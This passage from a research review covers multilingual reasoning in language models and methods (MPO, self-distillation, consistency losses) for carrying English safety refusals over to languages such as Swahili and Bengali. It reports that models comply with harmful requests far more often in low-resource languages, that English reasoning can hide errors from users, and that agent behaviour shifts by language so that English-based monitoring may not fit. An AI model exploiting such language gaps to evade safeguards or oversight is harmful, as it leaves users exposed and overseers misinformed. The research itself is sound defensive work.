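$$-\log P_\theta(Q_{\text{En}} \mid Q_T) \;-\; \log P_\theta(A_T \mid Q_T, Q_{\text{En}})$$

The left part teaches translation, and the right part teaches the model to solve the problem in Swahili, given both versions of the question. For the bus problem, the model learns to write the English question between two markers and then a Swahili solution ending in *saa tano*. This combines the two routes, since the model translates the question into English but the user can read the steps of the solution in Swahili.

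A second stage uses reinforcement learning with feedback from the model itself:

1. The model reads the Swahili question and writes its English translation and a Swahili solution.
2. The training program extracts the English translation and gives it to the model, which solves it again in English.
3. If the two final answers match, the reward is 1. If they differ, it is 0.1, and a badly formatted answer earns 0. A small penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage.

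The method needs no answer key, but it rewards two solutions for agreeing even when both are wrong. If the model mistranslates the bus's departure as two in the morning and both solutions follow the mistake, they earn the full reward. In practice this did little harm. When the team replaced the self-feedback with rewards from an answer key, average MGSM accuracy hardly changed, at 67.9% against 66.9% for Llama-3-8B and 52.4% against 52.5% for Mistral-7B. English answers can also serve as a target for preferences and refusals.

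Zhao and colleagues trained on 2,048 school problems in each of ten languages, using half in each of the two stages. The table gives MGSM accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.2 → 63.2 | 78.4 → 80.4 | 84.0 → 86.4 |
| Spanish | 37.6 → 60.8 | 67.2 → 74.4 | 70.0 → 79.6 |
| German | 33.2 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 73.2 | 69.2 → 78.8 |
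| French | 34.4 → 56.4 | 63.2 → 67.2 | 67.6 → 76.4 |
| Russian | 35.2 → 54.4 | 64.8 → 72.8 | 72.4 → 77.2 |
| Chinese | 32.8 → 52.8 | 56.8 → 66.8 | 72.8 → 76.4 |
| Japanese | 20.4 → 46.4 | 49.6 → 57.6 | 64.0 → 69.2 |
| Thai | 12.0 → 45.6 | 55.6 → 59.6 | 58.0 → 69.6 |
| Bengali | 16.0 → 42.4 | 48.4 → 59.6 | 46.4 → 60.8 |
| Swahili | 6.8 → 45.2 | 32.0 → 57.2 | 13.2 → 49.2 |
| Mean | 27.0 → 52.5 | 57.8 → 66.9 | 61.8 → 72.4 |

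Swahili improved the most in all three models, and in Llama its gap with English halved. Mistral also gained 22 points in English, so better mathematics accounts for much of its improvement.

Most of the gain came from the first stage, which brought Llama to 64.7% without reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT on solutions in each language, with no English translation, reached only 59.0%, so writing the English question first probably added several points. On MSVAMP, a different set of school problems, the full method raised Llama's average only from 69.5% to 71.3%, slightly below the 72.1% from translating the questions into English and the answers back.

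The team also replaced each model's own translations with the original English questions at test time. Llama's Swahili accuracy rose from 57.2% to 69.6% and DeepSeekMath's from 49.2% to 73.2%. This closed more than half of each model's remaining gap from English, so translation was still the largest weakness after training. The rest of the gap presumably comes from working out the solution in Swahili. The team tested only mathematics, so the effect on everyday Swahili or on refusals is unknown.

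### Errors that translation introduces

Saji and colleagues call such failures "Lost in Translation". One example is a Hindi question about how long Mike spends each week writing to three pen pals if he writes each of them two five-page letters and takes six minutes per page. Qwen's QwQ-32B correctly answered three hours when it reasoned in Hindi, but when it reasoned in English, it read the sentence as two letters in total and answered two hours.

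They estimate that such mistakes account for 77% of QwQ's wrong answers on MGSM in low-resource languages when it reasons in English, and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA Diamond the range is 33% to 44%. These are shares of wrong answers, and English reasoning gave fewer of them overall. GPT-4o-mini labelled the errors and agreed with native speakers in 77% of 150 cases. It judged only whether the English reasoning had dropped or mistranslated something, not whether the model would have succeeded in Hindi, so the figures probably overstate how often native-language reasoning would have helped.

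Reasoning can also mix languages (code-switching). Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, tuned three reasoning models on six kinds of data in seven languages and analysed 80,532 responses. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the reasoning was mainly in English as when it was mainly in the user's language. Answers were more likely to be correct when the switching was accurate and less likely when it was frequent. These are correlations, though the analysis accounted for differences between models and questions.

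The tuning experiment gives better causal evidence. Training the models to translate ordinary sentences into English, with no reasoning, changed how they switched languages, while training them on examples of reasoning, whether in English, the user's language or a mixture, barely did. The translation training also raised accuracy by 1.7 points in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1). The effect was 3.3 points lower in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay, which implies a small loss there. In Lim and colleagues' results for their largest model, translation similarly helped only in languages the model reads poorly.

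### Cross-lingual Collapse

A model's reasoning can shift to English even when developers train it entirely on problems in another language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this Cross-lingual Collapse. The paper translated GSM8K, a set of school math problems in English, into five languages and used GRPO to train small models on the translations, rewarding correct final answers regardless of the language of the reasoning.

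At first, Llama 3.2 3B reasoned in Ukrainian. Its responses vary randomly during training, and some drifted into English. Those responses were correct more often, so training reinforced them, which made English more likely. Between roughly steps 100 and 250 of training, Ukrainian almost disappeared from the reasoning and accuracy jumped. The table gives accuracy on Ukrainian problems and the share of words in Ukrainian for this run and for several attempts to prevent the switch.

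| Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| GRPO on Ukrainian | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Same, with unlikely words excluded from sampling | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Same, with less random sampling | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| GRPO on Ukrainian and Korean | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5 | 79.6 |

A reward for staying in Ukrainian also prevented the collapse, but it lowered accuracy somewhat. The paper emphasises this trade-off, but with less random sampling the model kept about 12 of the 17 points that GRPO had added. A developer who wants readable Ukrainian reasoning can therefore keep most of the gain from GRPO.

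The paper links the severity of collapse to how little text a language has, but this explains it only partly. Thai collapsed in Qwen2.5-1.5B but not in Llama, while Ukrainian collapsed in Llama but not in Qwen. OLMo 2 1B, a model trained mainly on English, collapsed in all five languages, including Chinese and Japanese. Harder problems can also cause a collapse. Qwen kept 94% of its words in Korean after training on the school problems, but only 14.5% after the training set included harder ones. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of difficult problems, rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

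### Reasoning that the user cannot read

If the model's workings put the bus at 2 a.m., a Swahili speaker who could read them would notice the mistake at once, but someone who doesn't read English would miss it if the workings were in English. Mofakhami and colleagues stress this problem for high-stakes uses such as healthcare, where users may need to inspect the reasoning. A model could reason in English and then summarise its steps in Swahili, but the summary might leave out the wrong step.

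Asking a model to reason in another language often fails. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) studied agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools such as search or a calculator. The agents usually translated tasks into English and planned in it, and about 99% of their reasoning text was in basic Latin characters even for tasks in Hindi or Tamil. When told to write their thoughts in the task's language, two models rarely did so on tasks in non-Latin scripts. Gemma-3-27B did in 0.79% of runs and Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, in 0.08%. The study's fixed format used English labels and tool names, which may have encouraged the models to use English.

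The language of a task also changed what the agents did. In four large models, the steps taken in two different languages were only 71% to 73% as similar as the steps taken in two runs in the same language. Correcting for matches that would occur by chance lowers that figure about fivefold. Permissions or alarms based on an agent's usual steps in English may therefore not fit its behaviour in Hindi.

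Developers can make a model reason in the question's language more reliably by writing the first words of its reasoning than by instructing it to use that language. Mofakhami and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3.5-4B. The model reasoned in the question's language on 31.0% of non-English MGSM problems by default, 33.9% with an instruction, and 94.3% with a prewritten opening phrase. But the opening phrase also lowered accuracy on PolyMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 39.8% to 27.6%, and lowered the score for open-ended writing from 79.9 to 67.7 out of 100.

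### The two Tiny Aya thinkers

Training a model to reason in the user's language may avoid that damage. Mofakhami and colleagues tested this with two models built on the Tiny Aya base model, using training data that differed only in the language of the reasoning. Tiny Aya En-Thinker reasons in English and usually answers in the user's language, while Tiny Aya L2-Thinker also reasons in the user's language.

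The team mixed three kinds of data in every training batch. The first was about two million reasoning examples in English. The second was a much smaller set of translated reasoning in 44 other languages, most of which had no more than about 5,000 examples. The third was 4.9 million examples without reasoning in 67 languages, included to protect the base model's existing skills. The table gives average scores in languages other than English and the share of L2-Thinker's reasoning that was in the user's language.

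| Test | En-Thinker | L2-Thinker | L2-Thinker reasoning in the user's language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics (PolyMath) | 18.6 | 11.1 | 94.9 |
| Open-ended writing (MIST-OEG) | 85.3 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| Instruction following (Marco-Bench-MIF) | 52.8 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| Everyday common sense (Global PIQA) | 72.3 | 70.7 | 98.3 |
| Cultural questions (Macaron-MCQ) | 42.6 | 39.8 | 93.8 |

On MGSM, L2-Thinker was also within about three points of En-Thinker. The team concludes that reasoning in the user's language lowers scores only slightly outside competition-level mathematics, where the score fell by two fifths. The results don't show the benefit for cultural knowledge that supporters of native-language reasoning also expect. En-Thinker did slightly better on both Global PIQA and Macaron, which use questions written by native speakers. One possible reason is that the training examples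 were machine translations of English reasoning, so L2-Thinker may have learned an English way of reasoning in other languages. For now, the better argument for L2-Thinker is that users can read its reasoning.

Cohere Labs released both models, and in its model card it recommends En-Thinker for users who want English reasoning with an answer in their own language, and L2-Thinker for those who want the reasoning and answer in the same language. None of the paper's six tests measures refusals, so it is unclear whether the language of reasoning affects safety.

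Mofakhami and colleagues attribute much of the weakness in hard mathematics to the lack of a reinforcement learning stage. Adding one could bring back Cross-lingual Collapse unless it also rewards using the right language. Even with such rewards, training on a narrow task can weaken other skills. M-Thinker-7B, which other researchers trained with language rewards on mathematics in five languages, scored 32.6 on PolyMath but only 30.0 on open-ended writing, where L2-Thinker scored 85.8.

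In a smaller experiment, the team compared models trained on reasoning in one, two or ten languages besides English. As languages were added, accuracy stayed about the same and the models reasoned in the user's language more often, even in languages without reasoning examples in the training data. Training on all the data together balanced accuracy and in-language reasoning better than training in sequence or merging weights. Merging may work poorly for reasoning for the same reason that the translation merges failed, if each copy of the model has learned to write long text in a different language.

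## Using English behaviour as the target for other languages

Developers can use a model's English behaviour during training as a target for its other languages, instead of having the model reason in English every time it answers. For example, a safety-trained model already separates refusals from harmful answers well in English, so developers can train it to make the same separation in Swahili without anyone labelling Swahili answers. Methods differ in whether they transfer a gap between probabilities, word-by-word predictions, a ranking of answers, or the internal representation of a prompt.

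### The reward gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, carry over a gap between probabilities. For a harmful request x, a refusal y₊ and a harmful answer y₋, they define the reward gap as

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log \pi_\theta(y_+|x) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log \pi_\theta(y_-|x)$$

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens. The gap is large when the refusal has a much higher probability per token than the harmful answer. Harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, so without the division by length they would look improbable for that reason alone.

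On 100 prompts, translated for the other languages, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili, with unsafe rates of 9%, 15% and 57% respectively. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B showed roughly the same pattern of higher unsafe rates where the gap was smaller. However, the gap no longer tracked the unsafe rates when the team computed it as DPO does, relative to a reference model and without dividing by length.

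MPO trains the model with this loss, averaged over the examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\beta\,\text{RG}_{\text{target}} - \text{RG}_{\text{English}}\big)^2 + \|h_{\text{English}} - h_{\text{English}}^{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

The squared difference on the left pulls the target language's gap towards the English gap, which comes from a frozen copy of the model. The retention term on the right penalises any drift in the model's internal representations of English prompts. Here h is the model's representation of a prompt at its last token, and h^ref is the frozen copy's.

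Suppose the log-probabilities per token in English are −0.30 for a refusal and −1.88 for a harmful answer, a gap of 1.58. In Swahili they are −1.20 and −1.25, a gap of 0.05. With β = 1, the left term is (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34. If training moves the Swahili values to −0.70 and −1.70, the gap is 1.00 and the term falls to 0.34. The term reaches zero when the Swahili gap is 1.58. If the gap overshoots to 2.00, the term rises to 0.18 and the next step narrows the gap. DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. For Gemma and Qwen the team set β to 1.5, so the term reaches zero when the other language's gap is two thirds of the English one.

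MPO needs no new preference judgments, but it still needs answers translated into every language. Its data came from 100 harmful English prompts, with the model's own refusals as the preferred answers. Translating everything with Google Translate produced 700 pairs in seven languages.

### MPO against DPO

The table compares MPO with DPO on the same 700 pairs. The unsafe rate is the average on MultiJail over English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, and counts irrelevant answers as unsafe. The other columns average over English and the target languages each test covers.

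| Model and training | Unsafe rate (%) | Conversation (1 to 10) | Exam (MMMLU, %) | Mathematics (MGSM, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, before | 31.9 | 5.17 | 48.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 5.35 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| MPO | 5.5 | 5.25 | 47.9 | 55.5 |
| **Gemma 2 9B**, before | 11.0 | 6.76 | 58.5 | 77.2 |
| DPO | 10.6 | 6.86 | 58.3 | 77.3 |
| MPO | 6.8 | 6.80 | 58.4 | 78.8 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B**, before | 37.6 | 5.89 | 53.6 | 52.7 |
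| DPO | 36.0 | 5.93 | 53.6 | 53.7 |
| MPO | 30.3 | 5.90 | 53.8 | 53.1 |

The paper reports 5.98% for MPO on Llama, but its scores by language average 5.5%. Llama's Swahili rate fell from 37.8% to only 37.1% under DPO, but to 10.8% under MPO. Neither method clearly reduced capability. Llama's gain in mathematics came mostly from Swahili, where plain SFT on the same data did just as well, so the English target doesn't explain it. The team did not test translation or over-refusal.

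English worked poorly as the target for Qwen, giving an unsafe rate of 35.6%, about the same as DPO's. Qwen's MPO result instead uses Chinese as the target, since the model is strong in both languages. Most of the remaining unsafe answers are in Bengali and Swahili, in which Qwen often writes answers unrelated to the question, and training toward a target gap can't teach it a language like Swahili.

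In one side experiment, the team replaced each example's English gap with a constant 1.58, the English average. The unsafe rate was 5.1% and the conversation score stayed at the original 5.17. These gains nearly match full MPO, though the paper describes them as limited. English therefore seems to contribute little more than one number, which sets how far apart training pushes refusals and harmful answers. The English value is still useful, because raising the constant to 2.0 cut the unsafe rate to 2.1% but lowered the conversation score to 4.47. Using Bengali's small gap as the target made Llama less safe in all six languages.

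Removing the retention term lowered the unsafe rate slightly, to 4.9%, but also lowered the conversation score from 5.25 to 4.86. The English score barely changed, while the Japanese score fell from 5.26 to 4.41. The term therefore preserved conversational skill in the other languages even though it was computed only on English prompts, presumably because the languages share so many weights.

MPO's largest advantage over DPO appears when the training data is poorly translated. In one test, the model itself translated the English pairs. A version of DPO trained on them raised Llama's Bengali unsafe rate from 49.5% to 80.0%, while MPO cut it to 8.9%. Across the six languages, the unsafe rate averaged 34.5% with DPO and 5.6% with MPO. MPO also did better than DPO with each of three translation models of increasing quality. MPO's loss still includes the noisy answers, but the size of the gap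 it aims for comes from clean English text.

### Multilingual self-distillation

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, dispense with ready-made answers altogether. The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali. As the teacher, it sees the Bengali prompt, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training makes the student's predictions match the teacher's, so the model learns to behave without the English help as it does with it:

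$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}\big)_t$$

Here T is the answer's length, and KL measures how much the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities differ at position t. The weight w_t is the teacher's confidence multiplied by one minus the probability the student gives the teacher's top token, rescaled over the answer. Suppose the teacher's confidence is 0.9 at two positions. At the start of a refusal, the student gives the teacher's top token a probability of 0.05, so the weight before rescaling is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86. At a filler word, the student gives the top token a probability of 0.90, so the weight is 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on the point where the student would have started to comply.

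In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its predictions at each position, so the student gets corrections to its own mistakes. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer. Qin and colleagues trained both versions only on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, so the other six languages in the table were not in the training prompts. The unsafe rates are MultiJail averages and again include invalid answers.

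| Model and training | Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Exam (MMMLU) | Mathematics (MGSM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 8B**, before | 12.2 | 11.9 | 45.6 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 9.4 | 44.6 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| MPO | 1.7 | 3.3 | 35.3 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Off-policy | 1.9 | 2.5 | 28.7 | 66.9 | 75.5 |
| On-policy | 1.4 | 2.6 | 29.4 | 66.8 | 74.0 |
| **Llama 3 8B**, before | 18.1 | 13.2 | 41.0 | 48.2 | 56.0 |
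| DPO | 3.8 | 4.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 | 53.1 |
| MPO | 7.1 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 47.9 | 54.3 |
| Off-policy | 2.1 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| On-policy | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 48.2 | 58.1 |

On Llama, safety spread well to low-resource languages outside the training set. The on-policy version cut the failure rate from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. Safety spread much less on Qwen, where the Javanese rate fell only from 19.7% to 16.8% and the Swahili rate was still 67.6%. Most of Qwen's Swahili failures were invalid answers rather than harmful ones. For the off-policy version, invalid answers accounted for 57.1 points of the 63.8% failure rate and unsafe answers for 6.7. Qin and colleagues found that the model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a usable Swahili answer.

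The on-policy version kept general skill on all four models tested. The off-policy version lost 3.5 points in mathematics on Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen3 gained ten points in mathematics, but plain SFT on safe answers produced almost as large a gain, so the teacher probably isn't the reason.

Llama's exam performance depended on what the teacher was shown. When Qin and colleagues showed the teacher a finished refusal instead of the English prompt and the reasoning instruction, Llama's score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With the English prompt alone, it fell to 30.3%. The team suspects that the model learns a shortcut to refusal. Qwen3 showed no such damage, so a developer would have to check each new model. These exams also don't measure over-refusal, which is a risk when every training prompt is harmful.

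MPO's results are weaker in this comparison than in its own paper. On Llama 3, MPO was less safe than DPO in the languages where both do fairly well, though DPO lowered exam scores more. GPT-4o wrote the preference pairs in this rerun, which removes much of the noise that MPO was designed to resist. GPT-4o also wrote the refusals, whereas the original recipe used the model's own.

Qin and colleagues estimate that answers cost nothing for their method and $1,200 for the preference methods. This excludes the cost of the prompts, which professional translators had proofread for an earlier benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that poor translations would harm the method and that the model must already refuse reliably in English.

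### Ranking answers from English

The same principle can carry over ordinary helpfulness. The gain that DPO computes for an answer also works as a score for that answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, took a Llama 3 8B model with English preference training and used its gains to rank answers in other languages:

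1. The model writes ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts per language.
2. The team pairs each answer with the English version of its prompt, plus an instruction to reply in the answer's language, and computes the gain. They subtract a penalty for length.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair for DPO, with an added SFT term. The updated model then repeats the process.

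On 100 pairs per language, GPT-4o agreed with the ranking 66% of the time when the prompt was in English and the answers stayed in their own language, 59% when the prompt was in the answers' language, and 52%, little better than chance, when the team translated the answers into English. Even the best of these signals is weak, but it was enough to improve the model. Averaged over English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4% after two rounds. After correcting for answer length, it rose only from 12.3% to 18.2%, so about half the apparent gain came from longer answers.

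Yang and colleagues checked for a capability cost on four benchmarks in the same five languages.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| MMLU (exam) | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 34.8 | 34.9 |

All the changes are within the margin of error. Like similar checks, this one uses multiple-choice tests, which reveal little about translation, a skill that other preference training has damaged. In a separate run with lower-resource languages, the win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

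Zhang, Liang and colleagues argue in *CM-Align* that some English answers are poor, and that using them as references misleads training in other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues found a related problem when they taught open models to refuse by imitating OpenAI's o1-mini. Ambiguous refusals in the data raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 points until the researchers filtered them out.

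### Making prompts look alike inside the model

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, act on the prompt before the model writes anything. They run ordinary DPO on English pairs and add a multilingual consistency loss, which needs only translated prompts. For each prompt, they take the model's representation of it in every language, scale each one to length 1 and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, show how many separate directions the columns cover. If all the languages point the same way, only σ₁ is above zero. The loss is

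$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds. With two languages whose representations have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the singular values are 1.10 and 0.89, and with τ = 1 the loss is 0.60. If the two coincide, the values are 1.41 and 0, and the loss is 0.22. Nothing in this formula favours English. English leads only because the DPO half of the training teaches refusals there.

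On held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, Qwen2.5 7B gave safe answers to 7.2% of Swahili prompts and 17.2% of Kurdish ones after English DPO alone. Adding the consistency loss raised these rates to 92.8% and 97.2%. On MultiJail, the average unsafe rate in five languages outside the training set fell from 8.1% before training to 3.6% with DPO alone and 0.5% with the consistency loss added. Gemma 2 9B showed similar gains.

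However, these tests treat irrelevant answers differently. Before training, Qwen's Swahili unsafe rate on MultiJail was 30.8% in this study and 98.1% in the MPO paper, probably because Bu and colleagues did not count irrelevant answers as unsafe. The consistency loss does well on both of the study's tests, but so would a model that refused anything sensitive in Swahili, and the main evaluation does not test for such refusals.

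General skill, measured on a multilingual exam, fell from 55.2% to 52.7% for Qwen and rose from 49.3% to 54.6% for Gemma. English scores barely changed. Bu and colleagues suggest that Gemma withstands the training better because it is the stronger multilingual model, though it started lower on this exam. Applying the loss at the last layer, their default, gives the most safety but hurts multilingual skill, while middle layers offer a better balance. This fits the premise of layer swapping, that language-specific processing is concentrated near the output.

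### A weak link to the English representation

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, question whether safe behaviour in English carries over to low-resource languages at all. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers on the team corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote each one with local references and phrasing.

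For each language, the team averaged a model's internal representations of harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. In English, the difference r_en is the refusal direction. They then computed how much of it the other language's difference r_ℓ retains:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{en}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}} \times 100$$

If r_en is (4, 0) and the Hausa difference is (0.2, 3), the retained share is 0.8/16, or 5%. In this example, the model separates harmful from harmless Hausa prompts, but along a different direction from the English one.

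At layer 16, the share was below 10%, and sometimes negative, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Local phrasing made little difference at this layer, where the directions for literal and localised prompts were almost identical. The models also gave standard refusal phrases a total probability of only about 1%, though this measure misses refusals that are worded differently or in the wrong language.

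The evidence is correlational, as Oppong and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the English direction differs from the African-language ones, but not that this difference causes the missing refusals. A model that barely understands Twi would produce the same pattern, and a tokenizer that breaks Amharic words into fragments might too. Poor comprehension can't explain everything, though, because in one Swahili example from the paper Mistral understands a harmful request and fluently complies. The paper also lacks a comparison language that has little text but its own safety training. Altering the internal activity and checking whether refusals change would settle the question. Miao and colleagues did this for the safety neurons that languages share, and Qwen3's unsafe rate on MultiJail nearly doubled, but their test does not cover Twi, Hausa or Amharic.

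The training results answer part of the objection. English training alone does little for Swahili in a model like Qwen2.5, as the objection holds. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) likewise finds that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated in low-resource languages than in English. But the weak connection between languages describes a model that has not yet been trained to connect them. When Bu and colleagues directly trained the representations of different languages to be more similar, refusals increased in Swahili, Pashto and Kurdish.

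It is uncertain how far this extends. The training studies include only one of the four African languages, Swahili, and self-distillation worked far better in Swahili on Llama, the family in which Oppong and colleagues found the partial link, than on Qwen3. The studies also test safety on prompts translated from English or made by mixing languages, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would refuse a request that a Hausa speaker phrased with local references.
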